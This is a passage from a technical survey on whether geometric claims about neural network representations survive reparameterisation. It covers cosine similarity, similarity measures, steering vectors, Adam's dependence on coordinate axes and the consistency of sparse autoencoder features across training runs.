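*Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) shows the same problem in recommender systems that predict a user's interest from the dot product of a user vector and an item vector. If training penalises only the size of the product of the user and item matrices, the coordinates of one matrix can be rescaled and those of the other inversely rescaled without changing the loss, but this can change the cosines. In a full-size model, one such rescaling gives every pair of different items a cosine of 0. In a simulation with 1,000 items in five clusters, three reasonable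 rescalings produced very different patterns of similarity. Penalising the two matrices separately makes the cosines unique, though Steck and colleagues leave open whether those values are the best measure of similarity in meaning.

The fault may lie in the training rather than the cosine. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) recommends forcing item vectors to have length one during training, since normalising them afterwards is too late. Its proof overlooks some exceptions. For example, rescaling the coordinates can turn the items (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) into (0.87, 0.5) and (0.87, −0.5), which keeps their lengths at one but changes their cosine from 0 to 0.5. With enough varied items, however, only the trivial rescaling keeps all the lengths at one, so the recommendation is sound in practice.

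### Sorting the claims

The table lists the changes under which some common claims keep their truth value.

| Claim | Changes that preserve it |
|---|---|
| A linear classifier can decode a property | invertible linear maps; also shifts, if the classifier has a constant term |
| Two differences between representations are parallel | invertible linear maps and shifts |
| Two subspaces share a direction | invertible linear maps |
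| Two directions are perpendicular | orthogonal maps and overall rescaling |
| One pair of points is closer together than another | orthogonal maps, shifts and overall rescaling |
| Two points are a distance of 5 apart | orthogonal maps and shifts |
| Some neuron is active only for dogs | permutations and positive rescalings |
| Neuron 17 is active only for dogs | positive rescalings |
| Neuron 17 has an activation of 2.3 | none that alters neuron 17 |

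Linear claims are therefore the most likely to survive. The table also shows that similar-sounding claims can differ, since "the model represents sentiment along a line" may survive a shear while "sentiment is perpendicular to topic" does not.

Some errors come from comparing objects of different types. A linear classifier has a weight vector w, which reads a property from h through w·h. A steering vector v is added to h to change the model's behaviour. Both are lists of d numbers, but when h becomes Ah, v becomes Av and w becomes (A⁻¹)ᵀw. Suppose v and w are both (1, 1), so their cosine is 1. If A is diag(2, 1/2), v becomes (2, 1/2), w becomes (1/2, 2), and their cosine falls to 0.47. The claim that v and w point the same way therefore does not survive the map, but the claim that adding v raises the reading by 2 does, because w·v is still 2.

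Deleting a direction v from h usually means subtracting the component of h along v and keeping everything perpendicular to v, so the result also depends on which directions count as perpendicular.

### The trained network is one particular object

The best reply to the invariance argument is that a researcher studies one set of weights. The angles in those weights are facts about the network, and training may have produced them for a reason. Several findings support this reply, including that rounding the weights can make two equivalent networks behave differently. Braun and colleagues trained ReLU networks with 1,024 hidden neurons on handwritten digits, then rescaled neurons, duplicated them or added useless ones without changing the networks' functions. When they added noise to the weights, test error rose faster in the altered networks than in the originals. If training rewards this kind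 of robustness, it could favour some coordinates over others.

Yao and colleagues accept that such geometry is real, but they attribute it to the weights and the training procedure together rather than to the function. On this view, generalising from the geometry requires showing that it recurs in other training runs. Comparisons by Nelson and colleagues suggest that angles between directions may recur even where single neurons do not.

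Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, studied language models with 12 layers and 125 million parameters. Oskin used the unembeddings to align two models trained from different random seeds, and found that their middle layers held concepts in frames about 90 degrees apart, no closer than unrelated frames would be. Oskin also added a training penalty that pushed the earlier layers towards a randomly chosen basis, and the models learned that basis with no loss of quality on later tests. The task therefore does not require a particular basis in those layers, although ordinary training might still tend towards one.

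Other geometry in these models did recur. At every layer, the output of attention stayed between 75 and 96 degrees from the direction of the final prediction. Averaged over five models, turning attention's values by 10 degrees towards the unembedding directions raised the loss 64 times as much as a random turn of the same size. Rotating the whole residual stream along with the unembeddings preserves this relation between two parts of the network, so it passes the invariance test that a claim about single coordinates would fail.

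### Choosing a geometry for a stated reason

Instead of accepting whatever angles training leaves behind, one can define an inner product and give grounds for it. Park, Choe and Veitch did this in 2024 with the *causal inner product*. They call two concepts causally separable if either can vary freely while the other stays the same, as a word's language and its grammatical gender roughly can. As *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) explains, their inner product must make the unembedding directions of separable concepts perpendicular. Their concrete proposal is

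⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀΣ⁻¹v,

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the unembeddings over the vocabulary.

This quantity survives every invertible linear map B of the unembeddings. The map turns u into Bu, v into Bv and Σ into BΣBᵀ, so the new inner product is

uᵀBᵀ(BΣBᵀ)⁻¹Bv = uᵀΣ⁻¹v.

For example, suppose a vocabulary has four tokens at (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Their covariance Σ is the identity matrix, and (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular. The map diag(2, 1/2) sends these two vectors to (2, 1/2) and (2, −1/2) and changes Σ to diag(4, 1/4). Their causal inner product is then 4/4 − (1/4)/(1/4) = 0, so they are still perpendicular under it, although their ordinary cosine is now 0.88.

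The inner product also converts one type of vector into the other. Multiplying an unembedding direction by Σ⁻¹ gives a direction in representation space that can be used for steering.

Invariance does not make the choice of Σ correct. Counting each token once gives rare words as much weight as common ones, and weighting by frequency would give a different geometry that is equally invariant. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) treats values near zero as evidence that two concepts are separable. But Yao and colleagues report Golechha and colleagues' objection that near-perpendicular directions are common in high dimensions and that rescaling by the covariance can produce them. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in absolute value. Evidence for the causal inner product therefore has to show that separable concepts are closer to perpendicular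 than suitable control pairs.

### What similarity measures leave out

Researchers who compare two networks also choose a group when they choose a similarity measure. Besides canonical correlation analysis (CCA), they use linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), which centres the representations and compares the scalar products between those of different inputs. Procrustes distance measures the difference that remains after rotating one set of representations to fit the other as closely as possible. Neuron matching pairs up neurons and averages their absolute correlations.

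The table applies them to the four representations (±1, ±1) and to two altered copies of that set, one stretched by diag(2, 1/2) and the other rotated by the 53 degrees used earlier.

| Measure | Changes that leave it the same | Stretched copy | Rotated copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCA (1 is best) | invertible linear maps, shifts | 1 | 1 |
| Linear CKA (1 is best) | orthogonal maps, shifts, overall rescaling | 0.75 | 1 |
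| Procrustes distance (0 is best) | orthogonal maps | 2.24 | 0 |
| Neuron matching (1 is best) | reordering, sign flips, separate rescaling and shifts of neurons | 1 | 0.80 |

The right similarity measure depends on the claim. CCA suits the claim that two models contain the same linearly decodable information, while neuron matching suits the claim that they have the same neurons. A measure can also ignore too many differences to be useful. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* shows that a measure unaffected by all invertible linear maps cannot tell representations apart when there are at least as many neurons as inputs and the inputs' representations are linearly independent. For example, with 500 sentences and 768 neurons, an invertible linear map can turn any linearly independent set of representations into any other.

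Preprocessing the data can also change the group. SVCCA, a variant of CCA, discards low-variance directions before applying CCA. Stretching the representation along some directions can change which ones have low variance, so SVCCA loses CCA's invariance to invertible linear maps.

Two networks can get a high similarity score while computing different functions. In simulations of linear networks, Braun and colleagues tested how well one hidden layer could linearly predict another. The result depended mainly on whether the layers carried task-irrelevant information, and only slightly on whether the networks computed the same function. Comparing the scalar products between the inputs' hidden representations was reliable only when both networks were the same kind of small-norm solution.

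### Different steering vectors with similar effects

Steering replaces a representation h with h + αv, for example to make a model's replies more polite. When α is small, the output scores change by about αJv, where the Jacobian J is the matrix of derivatives of the scores with respect to h. Adding a vector v₀ from the null space of J to v does not change this approximation, because Jv₀ = 0. In the small linear network from the beginning, J is the second layer, (1, 2), so adding either (1, 0) or (3, −1) to the hidden layer raises the output by 1.

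Here two different interventions have the same effect while the weights and coordinates stay fixed. This differs from the earlier kind of redundancy, which changes the weights and representations together and so gives one intervention many descriptions. Even in the trained network's own coordinates, then, its outputs do not determine a unique steering direction.

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for such freedom in the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. For each of five traits (formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness), they computed v as the average difference in activations over 50 pairs of contrasting prompts. They then added random vectors perpendicular to v and scored the resulting text with existing classifiers. They compared scores using Cohen's d,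 the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, and treated values below 0.2 as negligible. Over 100 test prompts and ten random vectors per trait, d averaged about 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen.

The cosines between v and the direction of greatest variance in the same activations ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet the size of d never exceeded about 0.25. Some other tests gave larger differences. With 50 random directions, the average for sentiment was 0.27 in Llama and 0.29 in Qwen, and in tests across different kinds of prompt, some values for truthfulness and agreeableness reached about 0.7.

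Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute the similar effects to a large null space, which they put at 86–94% of all dimensions. The evidence for this is weak. They estimated the null space from directions in which activations hardly varied over 200 prompts, and they acknowledge that they did not verify that J maps these directions to zero. If each prompt supplied one activation vector, 200 prompts could span at most 199 of Llama's 4,096 dimensions after centring, so most dimensions would appear unused regardless of the model. The percentages are also inconsistent with the reported ranks. Llama's rank of 57 would leave 98.6% of dimensions unused, not 94.3%.

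Direct measurements of the output scores suggest that the perpendicular vectors are not in the null space. Adding one as long as v changed the scores 54–105% as much as v did, whereas a vector in the null space would have left them almost unchanged. Adding a perpendicular vector did change the scores less than replacing v with a random vector of the same length, with ratios of 0.47 to 0.73. But replacing v changes the representation about √2 times as much, so a ratio of about 0.71 would be unsurprising even without a null space.

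The experiments therefore show only that many different vectors lead to text that a coarse classifier scores alike, although the models' detailed predictions differ. This undermines the inference from "adding v makes the model polite" to "v is the model's direction for politeness", but better measurements might still tell the vectors apart.

### Claims that hold for every network

A claim can pass the invariance test and still be uninformative. *Causal abstraction* is a standard for saying that a network implements an algorithm. It uses an invertible alignment map to turn the network's representations into variables, some of which stand for the algorithm's variables. To test the map, one replaces the value of one of these variables with its value from another input, maps the result back to a representation and runs the rest of the network. The alignment succeeds if the network's output matches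 the algorithm's output after the same replacement in the algorithm.

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that with no limit on the alignment map, any network aligns perfectly with any algorithm for its task. The theorem assumes that the possible inputs are countable, that every layer keeps different inputs distinct and can lead to every output, and that the network solves the task and has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order. Roughly, the map can recover the input from the representation and compute the algorithm's variables itself, which is the computation that researchers attribute to the network. It can then produce representations that make the network give the required answer.

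The claim "some invertible map aligns this network with this algorithm" is invariant under any invertible change to the representation, since the map can absorb the change. It is also nearly always true, so it is almost uninformative. Yao and colleagues measure a claim's strength by the largest group under which it is invariant, but this example shows that a useful claim must also be capable of being false.

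Sutter and colleagues asked Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". They tried to align the models with an algorithm that first determines the order of the names and then picks the right one. Nonlinear maps aligned it perfectly with randomly initialised models of every size, even though these models could not do the task. In the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer nonlinear map was almost perfectly accurate throughout training, while a linear map's accuracy rose roughly in line with the model's own performance.

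Restricting the map to be linear makes the test more informative, but it assumes that the network encodes the variables linearly. Even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they may have learned part of the task. Testing on new data is another safeguard. When Sutter and colleagues trained and tested the alignment on different names, it failed on the new ones.

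## What makes some directions special: activation functions, normalisation and optimisers

Even when a network could compute the same function with its representation rotated, training produces one particular rotation, and it may favour some over others. *Preferred axes* are directions in representation space that the architecture or optimiser treats differently from others. Researchers call a set of them a "privileged basis". The coordinate axes are the usual candidates because activation functions and many optimisers act on each coordinate separately.

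### Singled out, aligned or meaningful

Discussions of a privileged basis often conflate three claims. The first is that the network or its training singles out certain axes. The second is that representations align with those axes, so that the axes look different from random directions. The third and strongest is that each aligned axis represents something, such as a concept.

An architecture can single out axes that the representations don't align with. The rotated network from the beginning broke when we put a ReLU between its layers, because ReLU turned (−4, 3) into (0, 3). Adding a bias of 10 to each hidden neuron prevents this. The representations of inputs a and b become (13, 14) and (6, 13), which ReLU doesn't change. The second layer, (−1, 2), turns them into 15 and 20, and a final bias of −10 restores the outputs of 5 and 10. Any other rotation would work too, because the representations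 had length 5 before the bias was added, so a bias of 10 keeps every coordinate positive. ReLU still singles out the two neurons, but the representations need not align with them, and neither neuron detects a or b.

In real transformers, the axes that the activation function singles out are often hard to interpret. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) saw good reasons to expect interpretable neurons in the hidden layers, since the activation function should encourage features to align with neurons and these layers are four times as wide as the residual stream. But they struggled to work out what most neurons did. The exceptions were about 5% of the way through the model, where neurons often responded to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings.

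### Activation functions

An elementwise activation function applies the same function to every coordinate, so swapping two coordinates before or after applying it gives the same result. With a rotation, the order usually matters. The table shows the results of applying ReLU before and after each change to the vector (−1, 3).

| Change | Change first, then ReLU | ReLU first, then change |
|---|---|---|
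| Swap the coordinates | (3, 0) | (3, 0) |
| Turn by 45 degrees | (0, 1.41) | (−2.12, 2.12) |

After the turn, even the lengths of the two results differ (1.41 and 3).

The same is true of every nonlinear elementwise function. Singh (2026) proves in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* that a function φ applied to each coordinate commutes with every rotation only if φ is linear.

1. Every rotation leaves the zero vector where it is, so it must also leave (φ(0), φ(0)) where it is. This requires φ(0) = 0.
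2. Turning (x, 0) by an angle t gives (x cos t, x sin t). If we then apply φ, the first coordinate is φ(x cos t). If we apply φ before turning, it is φ(x) cos t.
3. These must be equal, and cos t takes every value from −1 to 1, so φ(cx) = cφ(x) for every such c. The graph of φ is therefore a straight line through the origin.

Without a nonlinear activation function, a stack of layers can compute only what a single matrix can. A useful elementwise activation function must therefore be nonlinear, and this singles out the neurons' directions. The rotation-symmetric functions that Bird tests avoid this by acting on the whole vector at once.

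### Outliers in the residual stream

The residual stream has no activation function, and rotating it along with the surrounding matrices leaves the output unchanged. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues therefore concluded in 2021 that the stream had no preferred axes. A feature would then point in an arbitrary direction and contribute about 1/√d of its length to each of the d coordinates, which is less than 3% for d = 1,280.

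Tim Dettmers later reported that in large transformers, a few coordinates of the residual stream had values up to 20 times larger than any others. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) looked for the cause using a 200-million-parameter language model with a 1,280-dimensional residual stream. They counted any value above 6 or below −6 as an outlier. A typical layer had 20 to 60 coordinates that produced outliers over 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens each.

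Any such threshold is somewhat arbitrary, so they also measured the kurtosis of each vector's coordinates. This is the average fourth power used in ICA, calculated after scaling the coordinates to have mean zero and variance one. Apart from their scale, the coordinates of a random direction in many dimensions are like independent Gaussian numbers, which have a kurtosis of 3. A sum of features in random directions also has Gaussian coordinates. By contrast, a vector with only one non-zero coordinate out of 1,280 has a kurtosis of nearly 1,280. A kurtosis well above 3 is therefore a sign of preferred axes, but a kurtosis of 3 does not rule them out, since features aligned with the axes could have Gaussian values. The kurtosis of the model's activations was far above 3, and it fell to almost exactly 3 when the researchers randomly rotated them.

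Normalisation was an obvious possible cause of the outliers, since LayerNorm's gains and mean subtraction do not commute with most rotations. The researchers trained a model without mean subtraction and with one gain shared by all coordinates. It performed as well as the original, and its outliers were, if anything, more extreme.

Rounding error was another possible cause. Computers lose digits when they add numbers of very different sizes, so a network might benefit from keeping large features in their own coordinates. But rotating the trained model's weights hardly changed its loss. The researchers then trained new models with fixed random rotations wherever a layer read from or wrote to the stream.

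| Model | Kurtosis in the stream | Kurtosis in the coordinates the layers use |
|---|---|---|
| No rotations | far above 3 | the same coordinates |
| One rotation shared by all layers | almost exactly 3 | about as high as without rotations |
| A separate rotation for every read and write | almost exactly 3 | slightly raised, mostly in early layers |

All three models performed about equally well, so good performance does not require the outliers to align with the axes. When the layers shared a rotation, the outliers appeared in the coordinates of the weight matrices and disappeared from those of the stream. Rounding within the stream does not easily explain this. The outliers also largely depended on the layers sharing one set of axes, as if each layer added a little to the same few coordinates.

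That left the optimiser, Adam, which, unlike plain gradient descent, sets a separate step size for each weight. Elhage and colleagues suspected Adam because it was the strongest remaining operation that depended on the axes, but they did not consider this proved.

### Why Adam depends on the axes

Let θ be a vector of weights and g the gradient of the loss, and describe the same weights in rotated coordinates as Qθ. By the chain rule, the gradient in the new coordinates is Qg. A step of gradient descent with learning rate η then gives

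Qθ − ηQg = Q(θ − ηg).

The right-hand side is the ordinary step after rotation. The same argument applies at every step, so the two runs remain rotated copies of each other throughout training. This also holds with momentum, which replaces the gradient with a running average of past gradients, because averaging rotated gradients gives the same result as rotating their average.

Adam keeps two running averages for every weight, m for the gradient and v for its square. Apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero, it changes the weight by −ηm/√v, where η is the learning rate. This update depends on the choice of basis because squaring each coordinate does not commute with rotation. On the first step, after Adam corrects for starting both averages at zero, m equals the gradient g and v equals g². Every weight with a non-zero gradient therefore moves by η, whatever the gradient's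 size.

If the gradient is (3, 1), Adam's first step is −η(1, 1). Rotating the coordinates by 45 degrees changes the gradient to (1.41, 2.83), but Adam's step is still −η(1, 1). An equivariant optimiser would rotate the step too, giving −η(0, 1.41). Adam is equivariant only under signed permutations of the coordinates, which reorder the squared gradient entries without changing their values.

Singh gives an example in which this changes the function a model learns. The model's output is the dot product w = u·v of two weight vectors, and its loss is w²/2. The initial function is the same, with w = 1, whether u and v both start at (1, 0) or both start at (0.71, 0.71). With a learning rate of 0.1, one step of gradient descent reduces w to 0.81 from either start. Adam reduces it to 0.81 from the first start but 0.74 from the second.

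### Does Adam cause the outliers?

Caples and Neuhaus tested Anthropic's suspicion directly in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*. They trained the same 12-million-parameter language model on simple children's stories, once with Adam and once with SGD and momentum. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with SGD. Both models reached the same loss, but Adam needed about one-sixteenth as many steps.

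The comparison used one small model, and the optimisers differ in more than their dependence on axes, so the result is not conclusive on its own, although Caples and Neuhaus call it that. Combined with Anthropic's shared rotation, which moved the outliers without changing the optimiser, it makes a strong case. Caples and Neuhaus did not yet know how Adam's separate step sizes produce such large values. *S2D* (2026), a paper on making activations easier to round, cites further work in which making Adam less adaptive reduced the outliers.

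So far, there is much better evidence that outliers align with coordinate axes than that those axes mean anything. *S2D* argues that the dominant directions in a model's weights carry meaning, but that their extreme size is mostly a by-product of optimisation. Caples and Neuhaus mention early evidence, without details, that the outlier coordinates align with features found by sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as sums of a few learned directions.

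### Different axes, different solutions

Adam's dependence on axes can affect what a network learns as well as how its activations look. Suppose one class of points in a plane forms a single cluster on the left, and another forms two clusters on the right, one above the horizontal axis and one below. The best boundary between the classes is bent. Vasudeva and colleagues showed that a small ReLU network trained on such data learns a straight boundary with gradient descent, but a bent one close to the best with Adam. DePavia, Charisopoulos and Willett (2025), in *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?*, rotated the data by π/32 (about 5.6 degrees). Adam then also learned a straight boundary, which was worse than the one gradient descent learned.

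Their proof covers a simplified Adam that uses only the sign of each gradient coordinate, but experiments with Adam itself gave similar results. The bent boundary returned when they first rotated the weights' coordinates to match the main directions in which gradients varied. Adam's advantage on the original data therefore depended on how the data lay relative to the axes.

Before training, hidden coordinates have no such relation to the data. Singh studied them in a model that had to reconstruct a 40 × 40 matrix from too few measurements to determine it. The model represented the matrix as UVᵀ, a product that stays the same if the rows of U and V undergo the same rotation. Queries and keys have the same freedom. For each of twelve problems, Singh trained the model from its original starting point and from four randomly rotated versions of it.

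With gradient descent, the rotations made no difference beyond rounding error. With Adam, they changed the fitted matrix by 33% of its size on average, even though every run fitted the measurements. As a control, Singh reordered the coordinates and flipped signs, which moved the starting weights about as far as the rotations did but left Adam's solution unchanged. The rotations therefore affected Adam because of the direction in which they moved the weights, rather than the distance.

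No set of axes was better on average. The rotated runs' error in recovering the true matrix differed from the original runs' by −0.008 ± 0.017. Singh explains that this is expected because the initial weights come from a Gaussian distribution that is the same in every direction, so a rotated starting point is exactly as likely as the original. Adam's axes influence which solution a particular run reaches, but they are no better suited to the problem than any others.

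An optimiser's dependence on arbitrary axes can still increase its error. On the same kind of problem, Adam's average error was 0.570, against 0.201 for a version that used one adaptive step size for all the weights. Sharing step sizes only within each row of U and V was enough to make a third version rotation-equivariant, and its error was 0.461. Singh therefore attributes about 30% of the gap between the first two to Adam's dependence on axes and the rest to its unequal step sizes for different rows.

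The effect also appears in attention. Singh trained pairs of small transformers on addition modulo 47. Both transformers in a pair initially computed the same function, but one had its query and key matrices rotated. The pairs stayed equivalent under SGD, apart from rounding, but under Adam they differed from the first step, and by the end of training their products W_QᵀW_K differed by 56%. A rotation of the heads could not account for this difference, because it would cancel in the product.

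It is less clear whether removing the dependence improves large models. *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (Shirodkar, 2026) presents a version of Adam that respects several redundancies, including rotations of attention heads and rescalings of normalisation gains. On a language model trained long after it had fitted its data, the gap between validation and training loss was 0.67, compared with 5.88 for AdamW, a standard variant of Adam. *Directions That Don't Drift* (Guerrero, 2026) also uses a rotation-equivariant optimiser for queries and keys, and keeps their columns perpendicular. Accuracy on a small image task rose by 6.8 percentage points, but when Guerrero tested the parts of the method separately, the gain came from steps that did not depend on the gradient's scale, and none of it came from equivariance.

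### Rescaling affects gradient descent too

Gradient descent is equivariant under rotations but not under all the redundancies of a network. Doubling a query matrix and halving the key matrix preserves the function, but it halves the gradient for the queries and doubles the gradient for the keys. Suppose a model with weights a and b outputs ab and has the loss (ab)²/2. The starting points (1, 1) and (2, 0.5) both give an output of 1, but after one step with a learning rate of 0.1, the outputs are 0.81 and 0.585.

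| Optimiser | Output after starting at (1, 1) | Output after starting at (2, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.81 | 0.585 |
| Adam | 0.81 | 0.76 |

Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Trajectory*, proves that no standard optimiser avoids this problem if both runs use the same learning rate. For the runs to stay equivalent, a matrix twice as large needs steps twice as large, but its gradients are half as large. In standard optimisers, smaller gradients make the steps smaller or leave their size unchanged.

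Kim rescaled pairs of matrices in a partly trained 124-million-parameter language model and then resumed training. The change barely affected the loss at the restart but raised the final perplexity by 3.78 ± 0.42. Periodically rescaling each pair so that its two matrices had equal norms brought the perplexity back to within 0.02 of the unaltered run.

Optimisers thus differ in which symmetries of a pair such as U and V they preserve. Inserting any invertible linear map and its inverse between the two factors leaves the function unchanged. Gradient descent preserves only the symmetries given by orthogonal maps, so its updates depend on lengths and angles but not on the choice of axes. Adam preserves only those given by signed permutations.

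### Do separate runs find the same neurons?

Signed permutations still leave open which neuron computes what. Adam and elementwise activation functions treat all neurons in a layer alike, so two runs that both align with the axes could at best agree after their neurons are reordered. In 2023, Brown and colleagues tested for such agreement by training pairs of ResNet20 image classifiers from different random starts, at up to 32 times the usual width, and finding the reordering that best matched each pair's neurons. The correlation between matched neurons stayed nearly constant as width increased. Except among the narrowest networks, trained pairs matched less well than untrained pairs.

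Successfully averaging the weights of two wide networks is weak evidence that their neurons match, because wide networks tolerate noise well. Earlier researchers could average the weights with little loss of accuracy after reordering the neurons, which suggested that the neurons corresponded. But Brown and colleagues found that averaging also became easier with width when they did not reorder the neurons, and even when one of the two networks had random weights.

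When a second network reused the first two blocks of a trained network and kept them frozen, the neurons in its other layers matched the first network's far better. This helped much more than width did, and the improvement appeared in one kind of convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and in vision transformers on ImageNet. Brown and colleagues suggest that the residual stream carries the early layers' axes forward. The agreement therefore comes from the shared early layers and does not show that the task favours particular neurons.

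Later results mostly agree, including the comparisons by Nelson and colleagues. Bürgin and colleagues obtained stable neurons only with large fixed weights or with inputs that lined up with the coordinates. Oskin inserted a fixed rotation into the residual stream of a language model, between the layers that mostly combine information and those that write the prediction. Twenty-five runs with thirteen different rotations reached the same quality. But these results are averages over whole layers or models, so they could miss a minority of neurons that recur in every run.

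## Whether sparse dictionaries find a unique set of concepts

Individual neurons rarely keep their roles between training runs, but concepts could still lie along other directions. A layer may also hold more concepts than it has dimensions, a case that ICA does not cover. Many researchers therefore look for concepts with *sparse dictionaries*, on the assumption that every representation combines a few directions, called atoms, from a much longer list.

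### How sparsity picks out directions

Suppose the representations in a two-neuron layer form a round cloud. Any two non-parallel directions can describe every point with two coefficients, and no perpendicular pair fits the cloud better than another.

Now suppose every representation lies on one of two lines through the origin, along (1, 0) or (0.6, 0.8). The table gives the coefficients of two such points in two dictionaries. If the data spread equally far along both lines, principal component analysis would return the atoms in the last column.

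| Representation | Atoms (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) | Atoms (0.89, 0.45) and (−0.45, 0.89) |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 2 and 0 | 1.79 and −0.89 |
| (1.8, 2.4) | 0 and 3 | 2.68 and 1.34 |

Both dictionaries reproduce the points exactly, but only the first can do so with one atom per point. The multiples of an atom form a line, so two atoms can reproduce all the data using one atom per point only if they lie along the two data lines. Sparsity therefore prevents us from rotating the atoms freely. We can still swap the atoms, double an atom and halve its coefficient, or reverse the signs of an atom and its coefficient. The argument also works for three lines in the plane, where there are more atoms than dimensions.

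### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder learns such a dictionary from a network's representations. It computes

z = σ(W(h − b)) and ĥ = Dz + b.

The encoder turns a representation h into a *code* z, a list of K mostly zero coefficients, and the decoder rebuilds h from z as ĥ. The columns of D are the K atoms, and training adjusts W, D and b to reduce the average of ‖h − ĥ‖². In a TopK autoencoder, σ keeps the k largest coefficients and sets the rest to zero. An older design uses ReLU and adds a penalty on the sum of the coefficients. Both designs usually fix each atom's length at one and allow no negative coefficients, which leaves only the order of the atoms free.

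### When the answer is unique

Suppose two codes z and z′, each with at most k non-zero entries, give the same representation. Then D(z − z′) = 0, and z − z′ has at most 2k non-zero entries. If every set of 2k atoms is linearly independent, z and z′ must be equal. A dictionary's *spark* is the size of its smallest linearly dependent set of atoms, so codes are unique if spark(D) > 2k, as Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025) explain in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*. For example, three atoms in a plane, no two of them parallel, have a spark of 3. Codes with one active atom are then unique, but codes with two are not, because any two of the atoms can produce any point in the plane.

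Two atoms a hundredth of a degree apart satisfy the spark condition as well as two perpendicular ones do, although a tiny error could switch a code from one to the other. The *restricted isometry property* rules this out. It requires that

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for some δ below 1 and every sufficiently sparse z, here every z with at most 2k non-zero entries. If two codes both reconstruct h to within ε, then D(z − z′) has length at most 2ε, so z and z′ differ by at most 2ε/√(1 − δ). For two atoms of length one, δ is the absolute value of their cosine. The atoms in the two-line example have a cosine of 0.6, so their codes can differ by at most 3.2ε. For atoms 10 degrees apart, the limit is 16ε.

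These conditions make the codes unique for a known dictionary. Determining the dictionary as well requires data that combine the atoms in varied ways. If "tree" and "sidewalk" always appeared together in the same proportion, a single atom could stand for both. Suppose instead that in a three-dimensional layer some texts combine "tree" with "sidewalk" and others combine "tree" with "river". Each combination fills a plane, and the two planes meet along the direction of "tree".

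*Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) adapts a theorem on how much data is enough to determine a dictionary. If C is the number of ways to choose k atoms from K, then kC² suitable representations are enough to determine the dictionary up to order and scale, given the spark condition. For 16 atoms with three active at a time, that is 940,800 representations. In practice, the paper's TopK autoencoders recovered a dictionary of this size in eight dimensions from 50,000 random examples, with an average cosine similarity of 0.97 between true and learned atoms.

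That theorem compares only dictionaries of the same size. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, prove that a smaller dictionary that describes every representation exactly must sometimes use at least twice as many atoms at once. For example, if a dictionary has an atom for "tree beside a sidewalk" but none for "tree", describing a tree on its own takes a second atom meaning "no sidewalk". Their theorem requires every set of k atoms to occur together in varied proportions. With 4,096 atoms and k = 40, there are more than 10⁹⁶ such sets, so no dataset could contain them all.

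### What retraining shows

An autoencoder's atoms start in random directions and specialise during training, so separate runs may reach different dictionaries even if one dictionary fits the data best. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this on a hidden layer of Pythia-160M. They trained TopK autoencoders with 32,768 atoms on the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights.

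They then paired the atoms of two autoencoders one to one to maximise the total cosine similarity, once using the encoder's weights and once using the decoder's. An atom counted as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each. By this standard, the two autoencoders shared 42% of their atoms. For Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 atoms, the figure was 30%. When nine autoencoders trained on Pythia were compared, about 35% of an autoencoder's atoms still had no counterpart in any of the others. Some of these unmatched atoms were easy to interpret, such as one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases.

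Song and colleagues reported a more encouraging figure of 0.80 for TopK autoencoders, also on Pythia-160M. This figure is the average cosine between matched decoder atoms, not a share of atoms. If four pairs have cosines of 0.95, 0.90, 0.69 and 0.66, the average is 0.80, but only half of the pairs pass a threshold of 0.7.

The different measures probably don't explain the whole gap. Paulo and Belrose found an average similarity of 0.72 among atoms whose two pairings agreed and 0.33 among the rest, so their overall average must be below 0.72. Song and colleagues used half as many atoms, and Paulo and Belrose found that smaller dictionaries agree more. Song and colleagues also studied the residual stream instead of a hidden layer and chose the training settings that gave the highest consistency.

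The pairing method matters little, since Paulo and Belrose got nearly the same share when they matched each atom to its nearest neighbour. The threshold can matter a lot. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared autoencoders trained on small samples with one trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, 66.6% of atoms in one design had the same partner in both pairings, but only 2.2% also passed the 0.7 threshold. With 50 million tokens, the figures were 83.5% and 28.9%. A cosine of 0.7 allows an angle of about 46 degrees, but random directions in a space this large would almost never be that close.

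Findings about architecture also conflict. Paulo and Belrose found ReLU autoencoders more consistent than TopK ones, and Song and colleagues found the reverse. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, also found ReLU more consistent, but their ReLU autoencoders explained only 83% of the variance in the representations, against 89% for TopK at similar sparsity. Song and colleagues may have found ReLU less consistent because their ReLU autoencoders had many rarely active atoms, which lowered the average consistency. In their TopK autoencoders, rare atoms were less consistent, with an average cosine between runs of 0.51 for the rarest atoms and 0.96 for the most frequent.

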